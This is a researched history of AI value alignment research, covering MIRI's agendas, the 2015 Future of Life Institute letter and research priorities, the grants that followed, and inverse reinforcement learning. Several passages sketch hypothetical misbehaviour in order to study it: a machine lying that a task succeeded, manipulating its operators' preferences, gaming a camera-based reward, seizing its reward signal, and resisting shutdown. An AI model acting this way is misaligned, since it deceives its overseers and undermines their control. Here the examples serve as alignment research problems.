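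Soares's last approach was to build a machine that models its operators and does what they mean. Inverse reinforcement learning was a start, but the existing versions described preferences in terms of what a person observes. For example, an operator might ask a machine to take a friend into hiding. The machine could abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, report that all is well and use the resources it saved to improve the operator's life. The operator would see only the good news and the improvements, and might prefer those observations to the ones an honest machine would produce.

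A machine that aims to satisfy preferences may also try to change them into ones that are easier to satisfy. Soares saw no simple ban that would prevent this, since any question the machine asks affects the person who answers it. If the machine tries to work out what people would want after hearing every moral argument, it may find arguments that are invalid but irresistible. Once such an argument has persuaded the operators, asking them whether it is valid doesn't help. Soares thought modelling people this way was critical in the long run but hard to make immediate progress on.

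### The agenda for machine learning

The 2014 agenda said little about how anyone would build an advanced system. Taylor and colleagues assumed that such a system would use something like the machine learning of their day, made much more capable, and they chose eight research topics.

| Topic | What they wanted | A failure to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | A classifier that asks when its examples do not settle a case | Sorting tanks by the weather |
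| Robust human imitation | A measurable score that rises as the imitation improves | Operating on a person's brain to predict their answer |
| Informed oversight | Actions that an overseer can judge accurately | A plagiarised novel that passes as original |
| Generalisable environmental goals | Goals about the world, not about sensor readings | A photograph of a sandwich held up to the camera |
| Conservative concepts | Concepts that leave out freak cases | Extremely tiny screwdrivers |
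| Impact measures | A penalty for unintended side effects | Stripping nearby houses to build a new one |
| Mild optimisation | A system that stops when the result is good enough | Endless checks that there really are 1,000 paper clips |
| Averting instrumental incentives | A system with no reason to deceive people or compete for resources | Hiding a defect in its own objective |

"Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" (2016) divides the work into value specification, which helps people turn the goal they intend into an objective, and error tolerance, which limits the harm when they get the objective wrong. Some topics serve both, and the paper admits that the two categories are not clearly separate, since people also value protection from programmers' mistakes. Its topics do not include the theory of reliable agents, which was the largest part of the 2014 agenda.

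To handle ambiguous training examples, the institute's researchers built on a method called "Knows What It Knows" learning. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the examples so far, answers when they all agree and otherwise asks a person. Suppose it starts with 20 hypotheses, one of them correct, and people never mislabel anything. The learner asks only when the remaining hypotheses disagree, so each reply eliminates at least one. It therefore asks at most 19 questions and never makes a mistake. If the only hypotheses are "American tanks" and "dark pictures", a person's label for one bright picture of an American tank shows which is correct.

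The guarantee holds only if the correct hypothesis is among the 20. In MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the text of a 2016 talk, Jessica Taylor said the actual universe will not be on the list, "since your hypotheses need to fit in your head". Russell's broad prior has the same weakness. In addition, efficient versions of the method existed only for simple kinds of hypothesis.

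Mild optimisation is harder than it sounds. Bostrom had considered telling a machine to accept any plan that is good enough. But if its task is to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with 99.9% certainty, the first plan it considers may be to make as many as physically possible, which easily meets that standard. Taylor had proposed a machine that takes a large set of possible actions, ranks them by their chance of success and picks one at random from the best 1%. This limits the average harm. If actions in the whole set do 1 unit of harm on average, those in the best 1% can average at most 100 units, even if they account for all the harm. Designers still need a set in which a random action is very safe but one of the best 1% completes the task, and Taylor and colleagues named this as the main problem.

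"Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" (2016) described the purpose of all eight of its topics as keeping a system's behaviour aligned with the interests of its operators, where the 2014 definition had referred to human interests. The 2014 agenda had also called for machines that learn their operators' preferences, with a footnote adding "or of all humans, or of all sapient creatures", so the change is smaller than it appears. Both versions of the 2014 agenda warned that control of a superintelligent machine by a few people would be a moral hazard of extraordinary proportions.

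In her talk, Taylor explained why the operators came first. She wanted machines for concrete tasks, such as curing cancer or building a million houses, and thought "learn human values" was too abstract to count as one. She hoped such machines would be enough to prevent a global catastrophe, and that people could then build more ambitious systems under less time pressure.

### One word, three meanings

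For Russell, aligning a machine meant getting its objective to agree with human values. MIRI used the term more broadly, for whatever gets good results from a very capable machine, including limits on what it can do. A later account by a member of MIRI's staff, which Soares thought only roughly right, connects this broader meaning to Yudkowsky's definition of Friendly AI, which was about what a system does rather than how its makers achieve it. MIRI dropped "value" from the name because of this broader meaning, but on 15 July 2016 it was still calling its second agenda "Value Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems".

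The 2014 definition does not quite fit this account. A machine that has a bad goal but is too weak to do any harm does not pursue beneficial goals, so under a literal reading of the definition it is not aligned, even if the results are good.

Paul Christiano, an OpenAI researcher who had inspired several of the 2016 topics, later added a third meaning. An AI is "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what it thinks its user wants. An assistant that tries to get Fred his diamond, which is in box B, but brings box A by mistake is intent aligned. Its objective agrees with Fred's wish, but it is not reliable enough to be aligned in MIRI's sense. If Fred wants the diamond to pay for a murder, an assistant that brings the right box is still intent aligned, though few people would say it serves humanity's values.

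In practice, MIRI came to use "aligned" to mean something like "aimable". Its favourite test was to have an AI produce two strawberries identical down to their cells, without anything strange or disruptive happening along the way. The test involves very little moral philosophy, but passing it would require more control over the system than anyone knew how to achieve.

### Does the theory have to come first?

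When the 2014 agenda appeared, one reader doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced machines existed. He expected safety and capability to develop together, and had found that even a primitive prototype helped him greatly in thinking about safety. Another reader pointed out that bridge builders and aircraft designers had needed experiments as well as physics. He added that the human brain, the only known general intelligence, is a collection of learned rules of thumb, and he saw no evidence that these rules approximate some ideal procedure.

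Soares agreed that practical work was necessary and that people might reach general intelligence by piling up rules of thumb, much as evolution did, but he expected a system built that way to be very hard to align. He also argued that a design allowed unlimited computing power should be easier to find than a practical one, so if nobody can describe even the easier design, researchers are missing something basic. This is a good argument that researchers were confused about ideal reasoning, but it does not show that resolving the confusion would help anyone control machines that work differently.

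Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, had the same doubt. In 2016 it gave MIRI $500,000, which MIRI (2016) called its largest grant to date and planned to spend on both agendas. Before deciding, Open Philanthropy had arranged reviews of five results that MIRI considered among its best, all from the 2014 programme. The outside reviewers were seven computer science professors and a graduate student. According to a summary of Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), technical advisers thought the programme had limited potential to reduce risk compared with other research. There was also a consensus that the programme would probably be useless if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy made the grant "despite our strong reservations", partly because MIRI was early to articulate the value alignment problem.

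The following year, the head of the funder's technical safety work put the chance that the theory of reliable agents would be very helpful at about 10%. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories of reasoning were unsatisfying, but he knew of no case where a complete theory of this kind had helped predict or fix a fault in a real AI system. He noted that AI researchers were much more interested in value specification and corrigibility, so his criticism applies mainly to the reliability part of the 2014 agenda. Deep learning has become even more dominant since then, which supports the reviewers' view. Despite these doubts, Open Philanthropy continued to fund MIRI, with a 2017 grant of $3.75 million over three years.

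According to the staff member's account, the rise of deep learning convinced MIRI that the winning methods would be far harder to analyse, predict and aim than Yudkowsky had expected in 2001. MIRI also concluded that it would not have time to work out the details of coherent extrapolated volition before the first powerful systems arrived. It hoped instead to use an aligned machine for some limited task that would stop other AIs from destroying the world, and to leave the rest for later. The staff member has since given up on that plan. Speaking for himself, he wrote that alignment is not tractable enough for humanity to stake its survival on it, and that countries should agree to ban dangerous AI until some future generation is better able to handle the problem.

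## What did the 2015 Future of Life Institute letter ask researchers to do about values?

The open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in January 2015 did not mention values. Its signatories asked for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial". A longer research agenda attached to the letter discussed values in one paragraph, and also covered unemployment, self-driving cars, privacy and weapons. Readers often confuse the two texts, which have the same title.

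### The conference and the letter

The letter came out of the San Juan conference of 2–5 January 2015, where Russell spoke about value misalignment. The organising committee included Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2008–09, and the three founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. According to the Future of Life Institute, the organisers admitted no press and promised not to share anyone's talk or statements without permission. As a result, the public record is mostly the programme and some slides.

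The problem of objectives appears twice in the programme. A session on whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction, with Bostrom and Elon Musk among the speakers and Yudkowsky on the panel, included the question of whether "friendly AI" was possible. A session on law the next morning covered how to ensure that autonomous systems "do what we want" and who should pay when a self-driving car kills somebody. The letter's main demand, that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", is closer to the wording of the law session.

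The letter circulated at the conference, according to a participant's entry on the website of the Future of Humanity Institute (2015). Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, described the research priorities as a result of the meeting. Some of the drafting probably began before the meeting, since the agenda's reference list gives 27 November 2014 as the access date for one website. That same month, Russell's comment for Edge appeared and MIRI's drafts switched to "aligned AI".

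The institute's web page now wrongly dates the letter to 28 October 2015. Ó hÉigeartaigh was already writing about it on 1 February. The October date is probably when the institute moved its pages, because the same date appears at the top of its announcement of its first grants, which is dated 1 July in the text.

The letter had nearly 7,000 signatures when *AI Magazine* printed it as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* in its winter 2015 issue, according to an editor's note. The total was over 8,000 by February 2016, and the Future of Life Institute's page for the letter showed 11,251 in 2026. These totals are a poor measure of opinion among AI researchers because the signatories included journalists, filmmakers and students.

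The signatories listed first are better evidence. They include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the best-known researchers in deep learning, as well as Bostrom, Omohundro, Yudkowsky and Soares. Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, then graduate students, also signed, and helped write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" the following year.

### What the wording gained

Such a mixed group could sign the letter partly because it is so mild. It refers to "potential pitfalls" without naming any, and never mentions superintelligence or loss of control. Russell had complained that his field took the utility function as given. The letter makes a similar complaint more politely, saying that AI research had focused largely on techniques "neutral with respect to purpose".

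Someone who thought superintelligent machines were a fantasy could therefore sign the letter because they cared about self-driving cars. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed it and won one of the grants that followed. Two years later he still said he worried much more about job losses than about an AI system deciding to kill people, and he called talk of imminent superhuman AI a distraction.

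The wording also let people sign without agreeing on what values are, or on whether a machine should learn them, work within limits or simply accept correction. Russell and MIRI gave these approaches different weight, and a letter that chose one would probably have lost supporters.

The letter left both "we" and "want" vague. A weapon that reliably kills the people its owners choose does what its owners want. The word "beneficial" was presumably there to exclude such cases, but the letter explains "robust and beneficial" by the phrase about doing what we want, so it has no separate test of benefit. The phrase also doesn't distinguish the box that Yudkowsky's Fred asks for from the diamond he is after. This vagueness was reasonable in a letter meant to make the subject respectable. But the signatures can't count as support for Russell's particular account of the problem, since the letter doesn't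 contain it.

### Four questions about a system

The attached agenda, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), was more specific. Russell, Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute, and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, drafted it with help from two others and comments from many more, including Hassabis of DeepMind and MIRI's director. The version of 23 January has eight pages of text.

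The short-term section of "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", the document that accompanied the letter, covers economics first, then law and ethics, and then computer science, which it divides into verification, validity, security and control. The long-term section uses the same four headings for systems that might surpass people at most mental tasks.

| Heading | Question | Short-term example | Long-term example |
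|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did I build the system right? | Proving that the core of an operating system meets its specification | Proving that a system stays safe as it modifies itself |
| Validity | Did I build the right system? | Rewarding a clean floor, not the dirt collected | Matching a powerful agent's values to people's |
| Security | Can outsiders manipulate it? | Detecting intruders and flaws in code | Containing a system that might attack from within |
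| Control | If I built it wrong, can I fix it? | Handing a self-driving car back to its driver | Designing a system that does not resist shutdown |

Questions about objectives fall under validity. Russell and colleagues explained that a proof about an agent has the form "if φ, then ψ", where φ stands for assumptions about the environment and ψ for requirements on the agent's behaviour. The outcome can be bad even when the proof is correct.

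If the assumption φ is false, the agent may break its requirements ψ, or it may meet them and do harm as a result. Suppose a cleaning robot must pick up every small object on the floor, on the assumption that only dirt lies there. If its owner drops a ring, the robot meets the requirement by taking the ring. ψ itself can also be wrong, as with the vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt to collect it again.

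The proof shows that the system satisfies the requirements ψ if the assumptions φ hold. To conclude that people want the result, a designer also needs to know that φ is true and that people want any result that satisfies ψ. Nobody can prove the second condition, because nobody has a formal definition of what it means for people to want a result. Russell and colleagues therefore concluded that it is impossible to verify the specification.

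This is hard to reconcile with two other statements. The same document defines "robust" to mean that the benefits are guaranteed, and only two months earlier Russell had called for intelligence "provably aligned with human values". A proof might still show that a machine will learn what people want if people behave as the machine's designers assume. But the doubt would remain, because it would move from the result (ψ) to the assumption (φ).

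### Who decides what good behaviour is

For near-term systems, the research priorities document attached to the letter assumed that people would decide what counts as good behaviour, one field at a time. It treated this as an ethical question that depends on engineering, because a car about to crash can't use a moral rule that takes too long to compute. Ethicists and programmers might have to agree on an approximation that is faster to compute.

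One of their examples is a car that must weigh a small chance of injuring somebody against near-certain damage to property. Suppose it can avoid $5,000 of damage by accepting a 1 in 10,000 risk of an injury. If it takes the risk, and its programmers are consistent, they have valued avoiding an injury at less than

$5,000 ÷ (1/10,000) = $50 million

If designers make an autonomous car accept material damage to avoid a small risk of injuring someone, they value avoiding that risk at more than the cost of the damage. If they make it take the risk instead, they value avoiding it at less, even if nobody writes down a number. Russell and colleagues asked whether such trade-offs should be the subject of national standards and how to involve the public. They put these questions under law and ethics, so the short-term half does cover values in the ordinary sense, as choices for people to make and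 then build into systems.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", the document that accompanied the letter, first had to argue that long-term research was worth doing at all. It compared the research to home insurance, where a modest premium makes sense as long as the chance of a fire is not negligible. The comparison is a fair reply to people who would spend nothing, but it is less useful for deciding how much to spend or on what, because an insurance policy pays out a known sum and nobody knew how much risk this research would remove.

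### The paragraph on values

The passage on values comes last under long-term validity, after a discussion of whether a machine's learned concepts will hold up in radically new situations and another of the open problems in the theory of reasoning that took up most of MIRI's 2014 agenda. Russell and colleagues then suggested that people will probably want agents that act powerfully across many domains. They argued that writing out our preferences for all of these domains may be impractical, which makes "aligning" the values of such systems with our own difficult. They put the word in quotation marks and cited two MIRI reports. Apart from titles in the reference list, the word appears only once more, in the last sentence, where they hope that AI will remain "aligned with human interests".

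*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* uses the law as evidence that writing values down will fail. Nobody can yet turn a whole body of law into a utility function, even read literally. A literal version would also work badly, because legislators assume that somebody will interpret the text flexibly, case by case. The revised version in *AI Magazine* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) adds that the people interpreting it presumably already have background values that a machine may lack.

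This makes the argument much stronger, because it means that programmers could not solve the problem just by writing more rules. Written rules only work for readers who already share most of the values behind them. But legal systems get by with incomplete rules because courts can correct bad results and legislatures can amend bad laws, so the example supports research on control as much as teaching machines values.

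Russell and colleagues expected that a sophisticated agent rewarded for good results, instead of given rules, would try to manipulate its reward signal or take control of it. This resembles Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it.

In the cleaning robot example, a reward of one point per clean square at every step made actually cleaning the best policy, worth 955 points over 100 steps. Suppose, though, that a camera counts the clean squares, and the robot can spend its first step covering the lens with a photograph of a spotless floor. The camera then reports ten clean squares at every step, for a total of 1,000 points, while the floor stays dirty. A robot that can't reach the camera will never discover this policy, which is why "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" predicts the problem in systems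 that are "very capable and general".

They used these two difficulties to argue for systems that learn or acquire values while running. They suggested inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's preferences from behaviour, as one approach that might work. They also suggested learning preferences using a different model of how people think, imitating the way humans acquire ethical values, or specifying goals indirectly, as Bostrom had discussed. They did not rank these methods or explain how any of them would work.

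The case for having machines learn values is weaker than it first looks. Somebody still has to write the rule by which a machine infers values from evidence, and that rule can be wrong just as a utility function can. A capable machine might also tamper with the evidence, for instance by pressing people to say that they like what it has done. Learning does offer a chance to fix mistakes after the machine has started work, which a fixed list of values does not. Russell and colleagues claimed only that the approach "may" be viable, which is about as much as their argument supports.

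### What changed in print

The magazine version also changes the description of the person whose preferences a machine infers, from another "actor, assumed to be a reinforcement learner itself" in January to a "rational or nearly rational actor" by the winter. The new wording is clearer, but it makes it easier to see the assumption that people are rational or nearly so, which is doubtful because many people put off what they want to do and give in to impulses they regret.

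The quotation marks around "aligning" disappeared, probably because a copy editor removed them rather than because the term had become normal within a year. The magazine also removed the marks from "cyberlaw" and "containers", and Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) kept them around "aligning" when they put the paper online in February.

The conclusion changed more. Both later versions drop the hope that AI would stay "aligned with human interests". Instead, they vigorously contest descriptions of the research agenda as "anti-AI" and declare that AI researchers have a duty to make sure their work has a beneficial impact. By the end of the year, defending the project to colleagues had evidently become more pressing than promoting the word "aligned".

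### The grants

On 15 January 2015, days after the letter appeared, the Cambridge centre that had helped to organise the conference announced that Musk was giving $10 million for research, most of it for technical work on AI (CSER, 2015). He said that leading researchers had called AI safety important and that he agreed with them. The letter does not contain the word "safety", so his description went slightly beyond what its signatories had endorsed.

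The first round attracted nearly 300 applicants. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reported that the Future of Life Institute had chosen 37 teams to share about $7 million. The original plan was to spend about $6 million, but Open Philanthropy judged that funding the good proposals would take more money than was available and recommended another $1,186,000. The institute now gives the total as $6.5 million in *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. The announced and final figures may differ because the announced figure was for recommended grants.

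The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* summarises the 37 winning projects. On a generous count, eight were about giving machines values or ethics. The largest grant, about a fifth of the announced total, was $1.5 million for a research centre on AI strategy under Bostrom. Other grants funded work on liability, autonomous weapons, taxation and the stability of financial markets.

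Russell's project on value alignment received about 5% of the money. Its systems were meant to learn from people's behaviour while allowing for what people are unable to do. In the summary's example, nobody has cured cancer, but that isn't evidence that nobody cares about curing it. The project also dealt with machines that have too little time to think a decision through and must weigh further thought against the need to act.

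Existing methods for inferring preferences assume that people choose well, so they would conclude that a procrastinator wanted to waste the afternoon. Owain Evans proposed to build algorithms that allow for such lapses and compare their conclusions with people's own judgements. He also planned to study whether this approach could teach a machine all human values. Kaj Sotala wanted to know whether deep learning could acquire moral concepts the way people do.

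Other teams started from ethics instead of preferences. Vincent Conitzer's group wanted to build a system that makes moral judgements using rights, promises and motives as well as consequences. Francesca Rossi planned to put ethical principles into groups of people and machines that decide together, and Weld wanted planning programs to respect social norms against harmful side effects. Adrian Weller, who proposed AI agents that police other agents, acknowledged that people are unsure which moral system is best even for humans.

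The remaining project on this count was Benja Fallenstein's, at MIRI. In the abstract, Fallenstein cites the priorities document and calls its subject "the AI alignment problem", a name the document never uses. Much of the proposed work was on corrigible agents, which Russell and colleagues had listed under control, and on the theory of reasoning, which they had treated as a separate topic under validity. A fair share of the projects took up the document's single paragraph on values, but the researchers differed on what work it called for.

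The *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) named the grants and open letters as the Future of Life Institute's main results of 2015.

### From a paragraph to a principle

The idea reached the US government in October 2016, through the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research. The plan quotes the passage about deciding what good behaviour means in each domain, but its footnote credits the open letter, which does not contain it. Another footnote cites both the priorities document and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

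The plan also has a subsection headed "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment". It covers systems that rewrite their own software, and calls for research on monitoring them, confining them during tests and making their values resistant to self-modification. It also covers value learning, which it defines as inferring the "values, goals, or intentions of users". So the government adopted the idea, but gave it only a single paragraph and referred to users, whereas Russell had written of the human race. The plan lists the mismatch between programmed and intended goals separately, as "goal misspecification", among problems that face AI systems generally.

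Value alignment first received a separate statement in January 2017, at the institute's next large conference, in Asilomar, California. The organisers collected proposals from earlier reports, surveyed participants in advance, had small groups rewrite the drafts and then polled everybody on the competing versions. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) lists the 23 resulting principles, each supported by at least 90% of those attending. Under the "Value Alignment" principle, anyone who designs a highly autonomous system should build it in such a way that what it pursues and does "can be assured to align with human values" for as long as it runs.

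This is a much stronger demand than the letter's, and some of its supporters wanted to change it. Conn (2017) interviewed several of them for *How Do We Align Artificial Intelligence with Human Values?* Bengio thought "assured" might be too strong, since some human values are innate and may be inaccessible to both machine learning and introspection. He would have preferred a promise to do one's best. Toby Walsh, an AI professor who had also signed the 2015 letter, wanted to delete "highly", because even a slightly autonomous system should respect human values. Rossi would have extended the principle to systems that only advise a person who makes the final decision.

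Two other researchers raised the question of whether people agree on values, which the phrase "what we want" had let people avoid in 2015. Stefano Ermon of Stanford expected people from different cultures and backgrounds to have very different opinions about what the values are. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville added that even the values people agree on change with time.

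## Why was inverse reinforcement learning proposed as a way to learn human values?

Researchers proposed inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as a way to learn what people value without anyone having to write it down. It reverses reinforcement learning by starting with behaviour and inferring a reward function that would explain it. Russell posed the problem in 1998, sixteen years before he wrote about value alignment, but engineers already had a version of it. According to *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Kalman asked in 1964 which functions a given control system optimises.

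Early interest in inverse reinforcement learning was mostly practical, because people can often show a skill more easily than they can specify it. In the lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior*, Parr (2024) asks what you are optimising when you ride a bicycle. Most cyclists would struggle to write the answer as a formula but could easily demonstrate how to ride.

### What goes in and what comes out

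Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Their algorithms take a Markov decision process without a reward function, plus an observed agent's policy or a sample of its behaviour, and return a reward function for which that policy is optimal.

Checking a candidate reward function takes two quantities. V(s) is the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted, from following the observed policy starting in state s. Q(s, a) is the total from taking action a once in that state and following the policy afterwards. The candidate fits if

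Q(s, a) ≤ V(s) for every state s and every action a

No single departure from the observed behaviour improves on it. Longer departures don't either, because any better policy would need at least one step that is an improvement.

Suppose a robot watches its owner in a house with two rooms, a kitchen and a study. At each step the owner can stay put or change rooms. She always leaves the study at once and stays in the kitchen. Let a step in the kitchen be worth x and a step in the study y, with each step counting half as much as the one before. Staying in the kitchen forever is then worth x + x/2 + x/4 + … = 2x, and starting in the study and moving straight to the kitchen is worth y + x.

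If she left the kitchen for one step and then went back to her usual policy, she would get x + ½(y + x), or 1.5x + 0.5y. This is no better than the 2x she gets by staying, as long as x is at least y. Staying in the study for one extra step gives 1.5y + 0.5x, which is no better than the y + x she gets by leaving right away, under the same condition. So every reward function with x ≥ y fits her behavior.

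| Kitchen (x) | Study (y) | Fits her behaviour? | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Yes | She likes the kitchen |
| 0 | −5 | Yes | She dislikes the study |
| 0 | 0 | Yes | She doesn't care where she is |
| 0 | 1 | No | She likes the study |

A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) point out in *Value Alignment Verification* that a robot maximising this reward could end up with any policy. A reward function can therefore explain a person's behaviour perfectly and still be useless as an objective. The paper's stricter definition of alignment requires every policy that is optimal for the robot's reward function to also be optimal for the human's.

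Some of the ambiguity is harmless. The table's second row multiplies every reward in the first by five and then subtracts five, which changes no choice. More observation can resolve other ambiguities. If the house has a garden behind a locked door, nothing the owner does indoors reveals what the garden is worth to her, but somebody can unlock the door and observe what she does then. In 2017 Amin, Jiang and Singh studied an agent that acts for a person in a series of tasks and gets a demonstration each time its choice surprises the person. The aim is to keep surprises few.

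### Choosing among the explanations

Later researchers needed a way to pick one reward function from the many that fit the observed behavior. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sorts most of the foundational methods into maximum margin, Bayesian and maximum entropy approaches.

A maximum margin method picks the reward function under which the observed behaviour scores higher than the alternatives by the widest margin. If rewards in the two-room house must lie between −1 and 1, it assigns 1 to the kitchen and −1 to the study. This rules out setting every reward to zero, but the robot infers the strongest preference the limits allow, even though the owner may only slightly prefer the kitchen.

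A Bayesian method gives each candidate a starting probability and then raises or lowers it according to how well the candidate predicts what the person does. For this it needs a rule connecting rewards to choices. The usual one is the noisy-choice model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(α Q(s, a))

Here Q is the value of an action to the person, and α sets how reliably they choose the best action. They choose at random when α = 0 and almost always take the best action when α is large. Maximum entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, applies the same exponential rule to whole paths.

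Suppose the owner drinks coffee on seven mornings out of ten and tea on the other three, and α is 1. The robot starts with three equally likely candidates: coffee is better by 0.85 units, the drinks are equal, or tea is better by 0.85. These predict coffee on 70%, 50% and 30% of mornings. After the ten mornings, their probabilities are about 68%, 30% and 2%. The zero solution, in which the drinks are equal, now fits the choices less well than a preference for coffee, which the three cups of tea do not rule out.

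However, some of the ambiguity now lies in the value of α. A preference of 8.5 units with α = 0.1 predicts the same morning choices as a preference of 0.85 with α = 1, so the robot cannot distinguish a strong preference acted on carelessly from a mild one acted on carefully. With α = −1, the same choices would fit someone who prefers tea but tends to pick the drink they like less. The model excludes that person only by assuming that α is positive.

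More recently, some researchers try to estimate the entire set of reward functions that fit the observed behavior instead of choosing one. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) defines this set by the inequality above. This gives the problem a unique answer, but a robot still has to decide how to act on a set that includes the all-zero reward function. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (August 2026), a robotics text, still describes the original problem as inherently ill-posed.

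### Why it suited the value alignment programme

The programmer in Bostrom's example had to define happiness all the way down to memory addresses. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) replaces that task with one more familiar to computer scientists, finding the reward function that best explains some data. Russell presented IRL in his slides as a way to get "probably approximately aligned learning". The phrase plays on "probably approximately correct", a standard guarantee in learning theory that a program given enough examples will probably be nearly right.

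Inverse reinforcement learning also made Stuart Russell's demand for provable alignment somewhat more concrete. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he called the combination of "provably" and "human values" deliberately provocative. He hoped to prove that a machine would learn most of people's values, to the extent that their behaviour shows them, and that what it missed could not make it very harmful. The data would come from books, films and the web, which record "who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why".

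Ziebart and colleagues had already used inverse reinforcement learning to infer drivers' route preferences from GPS records, on a road network with hundreds of thousands of states. The method infers a reward function, which is more useful than a copy of someone's movements. A robot that only copies its owner making coffee will fail when she moves the machine to another shelf. If the robot has learned that she wants coffee, it can look for the machine, and it might make better coffee than she does.

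Learning route preferences was still far from learning human values. The drivers' preferences were weights on about 20 road features that the researchers had chosen in advance. If such a list omits something people care about, IRL cannot learn it from any amount of observed driving, so the method can still have the missing-variable problem that worried Russell. The standard algorithms also take states and actions as input, whereas novels and court records contain mostly descriptions and judgements. The approach assumes that a reward function can represent what people value, which is a separate dispute. Russell's group at Berkeley soon identified two further flaws in plain IRL, and the Future of Life Institute's abstract of his grant project already centred on a "cooperative, game-theoretic extension" of the method.

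### People who choose badly

The noisy-choice model treats mistakes as random, but many human mistakes are systematic. If a smoker who wants to quit smokes every day for a year, the model assigns a probability near 1 to her wanting to smoke.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) tried to account for such mistakes when inferring preferences. With a grant from the Future of Life Institute, they modelled people who hold false beliefs and people who discount the future inconsistently. Someone who discounts inconsistently might choose $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day arrives, they change their mind and take the $100.

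The main example Evans and colleagues use is Alice, who is looking for lunch. Suppose a donut is worth 10 to her and a meal at the vegetarian café 16, and she divides the value of anything d steps away by 1 + d. At the start, the donut shop is three steps away and the café five, so the donut is worth 2.5 to her and the café meal about 2.7, and she sets off for the café. Two steps later, the donut is worth 5 and the café meal 4, so she goes into the donut shop. They call her naive because she did not foresee this. Beth, whom they call sophisticated, has similar tastes but foresees that the donut would tempt her, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

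Their program reverses this reasoning. Given the path it has observed, it computes the probability of many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discounting and noise. An identical donut shop is closer to Alice's starting point, so a preference for donuts alone explains her route poorly. The program infers that either her choices are very noisy, or she is naive and likes the café somewhat more than donuts, but not enough to resist them.

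They then compared the program with people in three experiments. In one, 120 people who had already seen evidence that the walker preferred the café gave their highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In another, 71 people without that background wrote their own explanations. The program and the participants agreed on the three most likely kinds of explanation, with false beliefs and simple preferences ahead of temptation.

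In the last experiment, fifty people saw somebody eat at the donut shop twice and at the café once, after taking Beth's longer route. The program gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café, and 54% of the participants also thought the person did. A model without inconsistent discounting infers a preference for donuts. The 54% is too close to half to show that most people reason as the program does, but if people simply counted visits, nearly all of them should have said donuts.

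These experiments measure how well the program's inferences agree with those of onlookers, who can be wrong about what a person wants. Evans and colleagues listed finding another standard as a priority. They had also chosen by hand which kinds of error the program could consider. If a person really cared more about pleasures that come sooner, the program would still attribute part of that preference to bias.

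### Why more data would not be enough

Christiano argued in 2015 that this difficulty would remain with any amount of data. In what he called the easy goal inference problem, a researcher has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The researcher only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thought even this problem was wide open.

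Christiano argued that predictive accuracy is the wrong target. Researchers normally prefer whichever model predicts better, but a perfect model of a smoker predicts every cigarette, and a machine guided by it alone could only do what she does. To do better, the machine has to know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes. For Christiano, the model of her errors is therefore "the main affair", and he expected writing one to be about as hard as writing a complete model of human behaviour. He also saw no guarantee that the brain is optimising anything people would endorse. If it has a single objective, he thought, it is most likely something like reproductive success.

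He considered IRL a particularly promising approach because researchers could build and test systems straight away. He expected simple error models to work well enough for driving from one place to another, but doubted that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that a person's behaviour rules out no reward function unless the observer makes assumptions about how the person turns rewards into behaviour. They split a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill and bias. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). Any policy is compatible with any reward function, because some planner produces that policy regardless of the reward.

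Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Take somebody who drinks coffee every morning:

| What she wants | How she chooses | Her behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Picks the best option | Coffee every morning |
| Anything but coffee | Picks the worst option | Coffee every morning |
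| Nothing in particular | Always has coffee | Coffee every morning |

Putting a minus sign on both the reward function and the planner reverses what a person is assumed to want but predicts the same behavior. The new program is hardly any longer than the original, so a robot that prefers short explanations still can't tell whether to bring her coffee or hide it.

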